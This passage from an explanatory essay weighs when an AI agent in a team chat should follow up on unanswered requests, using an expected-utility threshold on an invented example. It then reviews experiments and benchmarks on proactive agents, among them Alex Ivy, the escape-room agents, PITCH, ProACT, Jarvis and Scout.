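Eric Horvitz, one of the researchers who later studied the Viva briefing, described this way of deciding in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could help schedule a meeting, but could only estimate from the text whether the user wanted help. Horvitz proposed that software compare the expected utility of acting with that of not acting, where expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Acting is better once the probability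 that the user wants help passes a threshold.

In Sofia's case, with doing nothing set at zero, the threshold is:

average cost of a mistaken follow-up ÷ (gain if Daniel forgot + average cost of a mistaken follow-up)

Based on the silence alone, a mistaken public follow-up loses 1.79 points on average, so the threshold for asking is 1.79 ÷ 6.79, or about 0.26. The probability that Daniel forgot is only 0.20. After the search it rises to 0.30, but a mistake now loses 2.29 points on average because waiting and refusing make up more of the remaining possibilities. This raises the threshold to about 0.31, so the probability that Daniel forgot is still slightly too low for the agent to ask.

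Horvitz included a middle option, in which the software asks the user before acting. Asking can make sense when the evidence is too weak to justify acting, because an unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unwanted action. In a team channel, though, the question may cause most of the harm, since Daniel has to answer it publicly even if the agent then does nothing.

LookOut also served one person, who got both its help and its mistakes. In the channel, Sofia gets much of the benefit when a follow-up succeeds, while Daniel bears most of the burden when one is mistaken. Adding their points together makes sense only if the team accepts this exchange. Daniel might not, especially if Sofia's requests regularly put him in this position.

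### When following up wins

The result depends heavily on the numbers. The first row of the table below shows the original example, in which the agent knows only that 48 hours have passed. Each later row changes one thing about that example.

| Change | Probability that Daniel forgot | Public follow-up | Private follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | −0.44 | +0.28 |
| A successful follow-up gains 10, because the team could lose the venue | 0.20 | +0.55 | +1.27 |
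| Every mistaken public follow-up costs only 1 | 0.20 | +0.19 | +0.59 |
| The prior for forgetting is 0.30, with the others reduced in proportion | 0.38 | +0.76 | +1.32 |
| The prior for refusing is 0.25, and for working on it elsewhere 0.20 | 0.18 | −1.03 | −0.06 |
| The agent sees a clue that is three times as likely if Daniel forgot | 0.43 | +1.11 | +1.62 |

A public follow-up is worthwhile if forgetting would do enough harm, even without better evidence about Daniel. It breaks even at a gain of about 7.2 points instead of five. This is a good reason to follow up on a payment due tomorrow, even if Daniel is probably dealing with it.

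The third row resembles a routine code review, where few people are embarrassed to be asked about a delay. In the last row, the clue might be that Daniel has just returned from vacation to hundreds of unread messages. That would be more persuasive than another search for linked work, because someone who doesn't reply while on vacation is seldom refusing the request.

Even a private follow-up can be slightly worse than none, for example if Daniel often turns down requests by ignoring them. Sofia may know he does this, but an agent that has read only the thread would not.

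Teams can give Claude some of this information through standing instructions. Anthropic gives the example of inviting it to join in on "anything about the deploy pipeline", the automated steps that release new software. A mistaken question there would probably do little harm, while a missed failure could do a lot. A team could also tell Claude never to chase decisions about contracts. That instruction would have protected Ruth without revealing which contract she was negotiating.

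### How follow-ups could change later silences

The calculation treats the chance of silence under each explanation as fixed. Reliable follow-ups would probably change those chances, and so change what a quiet thread means. Neither Anthropic's announcements nor the Team Agent study tests this argument.

Suppose the agent follows up publicly on every request that goes unanswered for 48 hours. Daniel learns that waiting quietly gets his name posted in the channel. The next time he wants to put off a decision, he writes "looking into it" on the first day. If his colleagues do the same, the chance of silence might fall from 0.5 to 0.2 for people working elsewhere, from 0.8 to 0.3 for those waiting, and from 0.9 to 0.4 for those refusing. People who have forgotten don't write anything, so their chance stays at 0.9.

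When a thread does go quiet, the probability that somebody forgot is now about 0.32 instead of 0.20, and a public follow-up is worth about +0.48. The agent's record would show its follow-ups becoming more accurate even though its judgment had not improved, because people in the channel had changed their behavior to avoid it.

Some of the uncertainty that used to come with silence would now come with replies such as "looking into it," which could mean that Daniel was working on the request, waiting, or hoping Sofia would lose interest. He might also write it in good faith and then forget, and an agent that looked only for missing replies would not notice.

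People do adapt to tools this way, like the Viva briefing user who put action items in emails. Anthropic suggests that people add a check mark to threads they consider closed and tell their digest routine to skip them. Adding the check mark takes a second and also gives colleagues useful information. Unlike "looking into it", a check mark has only one likely meaning, at least if everyone uses it the same way.

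A missing follow-up would also become evidence that a request hadn't been forgotten. Suppose Viktor sees Sofia's request after four days and notices that the agent hasn't chased it. He knows it follows up on 90 percent of forgotten requests and 30 percent of the rest. If he first thought there was a 0.20 probability that Daniel had forgotten, he should now lower it to about 0.03, and he would reasonably leave the matter alone.

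But Claude might have gone to sleep in that channel, or somebody might have disabled the routine that checked for old requests. The absence of a follow-up would then be no evidence, and the right figure would still be 0.20. This risk is specific to reliable agents, because Viktor would infer nothing from the silence of an agent that followed up at random. A visible note of when the agent last checked the thread would show him whether the silence meant anything.

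Some of these changes could be good for a team. Sofia learns much more from "Not before Thursday's budget meeting" than from silence, and Cramton's dispersed teams could have used more messages like it. A new colleague would benefit most, because they don't yet know what Daniel's silences mean. If people learned from follow-ups to give a reason and a date, the team might later need fewer follow-ups.

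It's harder when a person doesn't want to give a reason. Daniel can easily write "I'm on it" instead of staying silent, but if his silence was a refusal, he can't say so without making the refusal open. To find out which habit its agent is encouraging, a team could compare how often "looking into it" led to finished work before and after the agent arrived. If the rate has fallen, people are probably writing some of those promises only to keep the agent from asking.

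## Experiments with help and prompts that nobody requested

The calculation about Daniel's silence used invented numbers, but several experiments have measured some of these quantities, such as how often people welcome a message they didn't ask for and how it affects their work. Before testing AI agents, researchers studied people helping each other and found that even a capable teammate's help could have drawbacks.

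### When teammates help too much

In *Harmful Help*, Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2008) had 272 students play a half-hour military computer simulation in 68 teams of four. Each player guarded a quarter of a map and had to disable enemy forces that entered it. Players could also clear enemies from a teammate's quarter, which the researchers counted as help whether or not the teammate had asked for it. In some teams, every player had 36 radar tracks to handle. In the others, one player had 72 and the rest had 24 each.

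When the work was evenly divided, teams that gave one member more help let more enemies through in the helpers' own quarters. When that member was overloaded, helping had no significant effect on the helpers' own work. The paper's broader claim, that helping leads to neglect in general, is weaker. The paper counts the result across all 68 teams as support, but it is the opposite of the prediction, since teams that helped more neglected their own work slightly less. This is probably because most of the helping took place in teams with an overloaded member, where the helpers had less work of their own to neglect.

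The same teams then played a second round. Players who had received a lot of help in the first round cleared fewer enemies themselves in the second, but only if a teammate could see their workload without having to check. Barnes and colleagues suggest that these players could count on getting help because such a teammate would support their requests for it. The analysis allowed for how much each player had done in the first round, but the researchers did not assign help at random, so other differences between the teams may explain part of the result.

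Porter, Gogus and Yu (2010) ran a similar experiment with 69 teams and found that helping improved performance only under certain conditions, such as an uneven workload. According to a summary in Social Science Space (2011), help was most useful early on, while people were still learning the task. Monitoring teammates' performance, which takes less effort than stepping in, had more consistent benefits. The ambulance dispatchers described by Martin sensibly watched a neighbor's workload before offering to share it.

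An AI agent has no quarter of the map to guard, so it doesn't neglect its own area when it helps. But someone who learns that an agent will catch every forgotten request may still stop keeping track of requests, much as the helped players cleared fewer enemies. This is only an analogy, because the experiment used a game and lasted two rounds.

### An agent that invited silent students to speak

The most relevant experiment with AI tested an agent that prompted people who had gone quiet. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, October 2026) followed 17 teams in an undergraduate course at a large American university. Of the 50 students, 48 agreed to let the researchers use their data. Each team worked on a problem in a chat for about ten minutes a week with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy. A separate program monitored the chat and triggered Alex's messages, for example when the team had agreed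 very quickly or a member had fallen silent.

Nine teams had a challenging version of Alex, which asked what-if questions and brought up people the team had not considered. The other eight had a supportive version, which invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out when the team had passed over someone's idea. The supportive Alex was not allowed to propose solutions or evaluate ideas.

Students rated the supportive version as much less helpful than the challenging one in every session. Some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". But its teams reported a larger improvement in how they worked together, starting below the challenging teams and finishing above them. These ratings, collected after each session, covered whether the team had combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Positive words in the students' spoken reflections followed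 the same pattern.

The researchers checked whether this could be chance by shuffling the two labels among the 17 teams 10,000 times. About 1.5 percent of the shuffles produced a change as strong as the real one. This is fairly good evidence for such a small study, but the researchers call it a robustness check rather than a confirmation because they noticed the pattern in the same data they used to test it.

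The analysis covers sessions one, two, four and five. The researchers left out session three because of a technical fault and session six because its task instructions were much longer. They also revised both versions of Alex after the first session. These problems affected both groups of teams equally, so they don't explain the difference between them. However, the supportive teams' lead at the end was measured in session five, and the trend over several weeks is based on only four sessions.

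A bigger problem is that the study had no teams without an agent, so it cannot show whether the supportive Alex improved collaboration, the challenging Alex hindered it, or both. Nixon and colleagues also raise the possibility that the supportive teams bonded over an irritating teammate. Their data fit this explanation too, since the teams that found the agent least helpful tended to improve the most. The paper does not report whether the quiet students spoke more after Alex invited them to, which would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

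Despite these limits, this study is the main evidence that prompting silent people may gradually help a team even though people rate the prompts as less useful. A team that surveyed its members after a week might remove such an agent too early. But the study doesn't show that people's dislike of an agent is a reason to keep it.

The students' silence also differed from Ruth's. They were in a short live exercise where everyone was supposed to take part, and Alex asked them for an opinion. A student with nothing to add could say so without much consequence, but Ruth could not.

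### Hints in an escape room

In the student study, teams improved with an agent that people undervalued. *Exploring The Impact Of Proactive Generative AI Agent Roles* (Mukhopadhyay, Salubre, et al., 2026), a CHI paper, reports nearly the reverse from an experiment with escape-room puzzles. Six groups of four people had 20 minutes for each of three puzzles, whose clues were split between two screens. Each group solved one puzzle without AI, one with a peer agent called Ava, and one with a facilitator agent called Fiona.

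Ava announced "I have a thought!" about every three minutes and read out an idea. The researchers had prepared six ideas for each puzzle using an AI model that did not know the solution. About half of them connected the right clues, and none gave away the answer. People could also type questions to Ava. Fiona suggested how to divide the work, reminded the group of the time and posted short summaries of the discussion.

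Groups scored highest with Fiona and lowest with Ava, a statistically significant difference. Neither agent's scores differed significantly from those without AI, though both comparisons came close, and six groups are too few to rule out a real effect. The study therefore does not establish that Ava made groups perform worse than they would have without AI. People reported a higher workload with Ava than with Fiona or without AI.

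Participants still rated Ava's recommendations higher than Fiona's for improving their coordination. One explanation is that a useful hint is easy to remember. One participant recalled that Ava "popped up" exactly when the group had been "pursuing an idea for some time" without success. People also valued Ava for decoding Morse code and remembering details. One participant credited Ava's hints for most of their group's solutions.

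The same hints could break a group's concentration or encourage people to rely on Ava too much. Some groups considered Ava's ideas more carefully as they went on. Others relied on it at first and were later disillusioned, or quickly became frustrated and stopped paying attention to it. Fiona was easier to ignore, and 20 of the 24 participants reported forgetting or ignoring it at some point. But one of its summaries mentioned an overlooked detail, an "offset 30", which got everyone to focus on the same clue and solve the puzzle.

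Both agents spoke on a timer, so the one that arrived just when a group was stuck did so by luck. An agent that could recognize when a group was stuck might have kept the benefits while interrupting less. The two agents also gave different kinds of help, and half of Ava's ideas led nowhere, so the results don't isolate the effect of speaking unprompted. One participant who lost trust in Ava, the first agent, later discouraged teammates from even looking at Fiona.

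### After a commit or during an edit

A study of software developers tested moments tied to the work itself. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, built a feature for a code editor made by JetBrains, where two of the researchers worked. It offered suggestions for improving code, and 15 professional developers used it in their normal work for five days. The feature made 229 offers in three situations:

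- After a developer had committed a set of changes, it made 155 offers, and developers opened 52 percent.
- After a developer had given the AI an unclear instruction, it made 35 offers, and developers opened 46 percent.
- After a developer had rejected an edit by the AI, it made 39 offers. Developers opened 31 percent and dismissed 62 percent.

One developer said that after a commit they were "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code". Another said the offers that came after a rejected edit were like advertising. Someone who has just turned down the AI's suggestion has reason not to want another, so the low figure may reflect annoyance with the AI as much as bad timing.

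Developers also spent an average of 45 seconds considering a suggestion when the feature had started the chat, compared with 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. But developers probably start chats themselves when they have harder problems, and a quick response can also be a less careful one.

Developers did not necessarily use the offers they opened, and only 27 percent of them considered the suggestions in the chat reliable. The number of computers sending data fell from 18 on the first day to eight on the fifth, so the later figures come from fewer people, who may have liked the feature more.

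This study concerns individuals. A commit is a natural break for the person who made it, and only that person sees the offer of help. A team seldom has a break that suits everyone. When an engineer finishes a change and posts about it in the channel, a colleague may be halfway through another change, and an agent that replies there interrupts them both.

### Letting participants choose the moment

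*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes PITCH, a benchmark (a standard test for AI models). To find out when an interruption would suit a whole group, the researchers asked its members. They had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four. The groups spent 15 to 25 minutes discussing a research question or planning something like a weekend trip.

Afterward, participants wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as the price of a bus fare. Each participant then reread the conversation and marked the best point for each message and the range of points where it would have been acceptable. They could also mark that a message should not appear at all. This produced 1,091 judgments of 384 messages.

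For 77 percent of the messages, at least one moment was acceptable to every participant, but they all chose the same best moment for only 30 percent. Some messages had two good moments. A suggestion about snacks, for example, fitted when the group first mentioned food and again when it returned to the subject much later.

The researchers then gave 15 AI models the finished messages and asked them only when to post each one. They tested most of the models in two configurations. In the most realistic version, a model read the conversation one message at a time and decided after each whether to post. It could not reverse a decision to post.

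| Who chose the moment, and what they could see | Matched someone's best point | Fell within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, one message at a time | 19.0 percent | 50.5 percent |
| Models, with the next five messages visible | 22.4 percent | 52.2 percent |
| Models, with the whole conversation visible | 57.8 percent | 92.7 percent |
| People from outside the group, one message at a time | 23.7 percent | 53.7 percent |
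| Random choice | 3.7 percent | 25.5 percent |

When the models decided in real time, they posted too early for everyone in 46.4 percent of cases and too late for everyone in 1 percent. The outsiders were also too early in 39.7 percent of cases, so part of the difficulty comes from not knowing where a conversation will go.

Models may also interrupt too soon partly because they have to decide so many times whether to speak. Suppose a model wrongly decides to speak after only 5 percent of the messages that come before the acceptable range. If the range starts after 20 messages, the model will still interrupt too soon in about 64 percent of conversations (1 − 0.95²⁰).

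The models' written reasoning suggests another cause, which is that they rarely consider waiting for a better time to post. When they decided to post, 92.8 percent of their justifications were that the message was relevant at that point, and only 0.14 percent addressed whether to wait. Anthropic's published examples of how it grades Claude Tag mention usefulness and confidence, but they also leave out whether it would be better to post later.

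Wang and colleagues tested the timing of messages much more thoroughly than whether to send them at all. Participants had written the messages because they thought them useful, and only 44 of the 1,091 judgments (4 percent) were that a message should not appear. In an office channel, an agent would also have to discard many messages that nobody wants at any time. The participants made their choices in hindsight, so the benchmark can't show whether a message would have improved the conversation.

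### Judging whether to speak at all

*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a system and a benchmark that tests whether an agent speaks at the right times. The benchmark contains 3,244 points in conversations, half of which call for silence and half for a message. Most come from real meetings and GitHub issues, and 800 come from invented conversations with a problem planted in them. The agent should speak if the group has, for example, forgotten a constraint, started going in circles or left a plan without an owner, but stay quiet if people are already dealing with the problem.

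ProACT has an AI model first look for a problem in the conversation, then either stay silent or send a short message designed for that kind of problem. The baseline gave the same model the conversation and had it write the next message. With GPT-5.4, the baseline replied at every point where silence was the benchmark's correct answer, while ProACT replied at 39.3 percent of them.

The improvement is large, but the ordinary method was easy to beat because it had no clear way to stay quiet. Most channels also don't split evenly between messages that call for silence and messages that call for a reply. If silence were right after 95 of every 100 messages, and ProACT still replied to 39.3 percent of those 95, it would post about 37 unnecessary messages.

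How bad that would be depends on whose judgment one trusts. AI models labeled most of the examples, and two doctoral students reviewed only the unclear ones. Another AI model, used as a grader, accepted about 65 percent of the ordinary method's replies at points labeled for silence. Either many of the labels were too strict or the grader was too lenient. The people in the conversations could have helped settle this, as they did in PITCH, but they took no part in the grading. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the results need testing with people in live discussions.

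### Giving people time to correct themselves

An agent that finds a problem can wait before speaking. Conversation analysts have long observed that people prefer to correct their own mistakes, and that listeners often leave them time to do so. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that speaks aloud in meetings and is built to leave people that time.

Jarvis reads a document, such as a contract, before following a discussion. If somebody misstates a fact from the document, or the group needs one that nobody can supply, Jarvis records the problem and keeps listening. A second check looks for signs that the group has already solved it. Jarvis offers a correction only if the problem remains a few turns later, and it must cite the supporting sentence in the document.

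In tests on artificial conversations about 180 research papers, Jarvis stayed silent 97 percent of the time both when speakers corrected themselves and when they answered their own questions. It spoke up 91 percent of the time when the group lacked a fact and 77 percent of the time when someone stated a fact incorrectly. It missed errors more often than missing facts partly because many errors involved facts from other documents, which it could not check.

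The researchers also tried Jarvis in live video meetings with 23 participants. Of its 164 interventions, 163 were at least partly correct, and 85 percent came within two turns of the problem. Participants preferred a version that raised its hand and waited to be called on over one that spoke directly. This let them finish a thought first, though someone still had to notice the hand and decide what to do. Almost all participants also liked seeing the source on screen, where they could check it.

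Waiting works well here because people usually correct a misstated number within a few sentences or not at all, and the document shows who is right. Neither waiting nor checking a document would have helped the agent in Ruth's channel, because she was going to wait more than a week and no document the agent could read explained why. The design is still a good model for small factual errors. Oh and colleagues limited Jarvis to problems of this kind because it is much harder to measure whether an agent was right to step into a social one.

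### Facts that nobody has to answer

Unrequested facts can also improve a group's decisions, at least in forecasting baseball games. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (November 2026), Schumann, Bader and colleagues had groups of four or five fans discuss games to be played that evening, with four and a half minutes for each forecast. In half of the groups, an agent called Scout looked for gaps in the discussion, searched the web and posted what it found.

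Groups with Scout picked the winner 76.4 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for groups without it. In one discussion, a group that favored Boston doubted San Francisco's pitching, and Scout pointed out that the pitcher had done well lately. The group still favored Boston, but only slightly, and predicted that it would win by one or two runs. Boston won by two. Scout's fact supported the losing team, but it made the group's forecast of the margin more accurate.

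Scout made no significant difference when groups predicted the total number of runs. Schumann and colleagues point out that people were already poor at this task, so they may not have known how to use the extra facts. The study covered only 34 games, and an analysis of both tasks together found no statistically significant benefit. Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, the company whose chat platform they used. People could also ask Scout questions, so unrequested facts may not account for all of the improvement.

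Scout wrote 18 percent of the messages in its groups, but people posted at the same rate with or without it. This is weak evidence against a bystander effect, at least in a lively discussion where everyone has a reason to talk.

Scout, Jarvis and the messages in PITCH all contribute information, which people can use or ignore, but a meeting offer from Google's Team Agent needed an answer. Of the agents in these experiments, only the supportive Alex was mainly meant to get a particular person to respond, and students rated it as less helpful. An automated follow-up also asks a particular person to respond, so Scout's success is weak evidence that follow-ups would help.

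### None of them waited for hours

These experiments with AI agents also say very little about threads that have been quiet for a long time.

| Study | How long the agent followed people | What prompted it to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Student teams | About ten minutes a week | Quick agreement or a silent member |
| Escape rooms | 20 minutes per puzzle | A timer |
| Developers | Five working days | A commit, an unclear instruction or a rejected edit |
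| PITCH | 15 to 25 minutes | Each new message gave it a chance |
| ProACT | Conversations of varying length | Each new message gave it a chance |
| Jarvis | One meeting | A problem that lasted a few turns |
| Scouting agents | Four and a half minutes per forecast | A gap in the discussion |

None of these experiments tests a silence lasting hours or days. The student study ran for weeks, but Alex followed only the weekly chats. The developers' tool was available for days, but it responded only to people's actions, not to their inactivity.

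ProACT comes closest, because people on GitHub may take weeks to answer each other. However, the benchmark records only the author and content of each message, not its time, so a reply after two minutes looks the same as one after two months. The agent also gets to decide only when somebody posts, so it can't step in when a thread has gone quiet.

The strongest experiments on long delays are still those on code reviews at Microsoft and Meta, where reminders went out after at least a day without activity. Those experiments did not cover undecided proposals or polite refusals.

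Researchers could adapt the method behind PITCH to study unrequested help and prompts. At the end of each week, they could show team members threads that had gone quiet and ask when, if ever, they would have welcomed a follow-up, from whom, and in front of whom. They could also have an agent follow up on a random selection of quiet threads, leave the rest alone, and compare what happened to the work and to the people it had asked.

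PITCH let participants see each other's answers and then revise their own, which was harmless when the subject was bus fares. That would have to change here, because Ruth could explain her silence honestly only if Tom and the rest of the channel could not read her answer.
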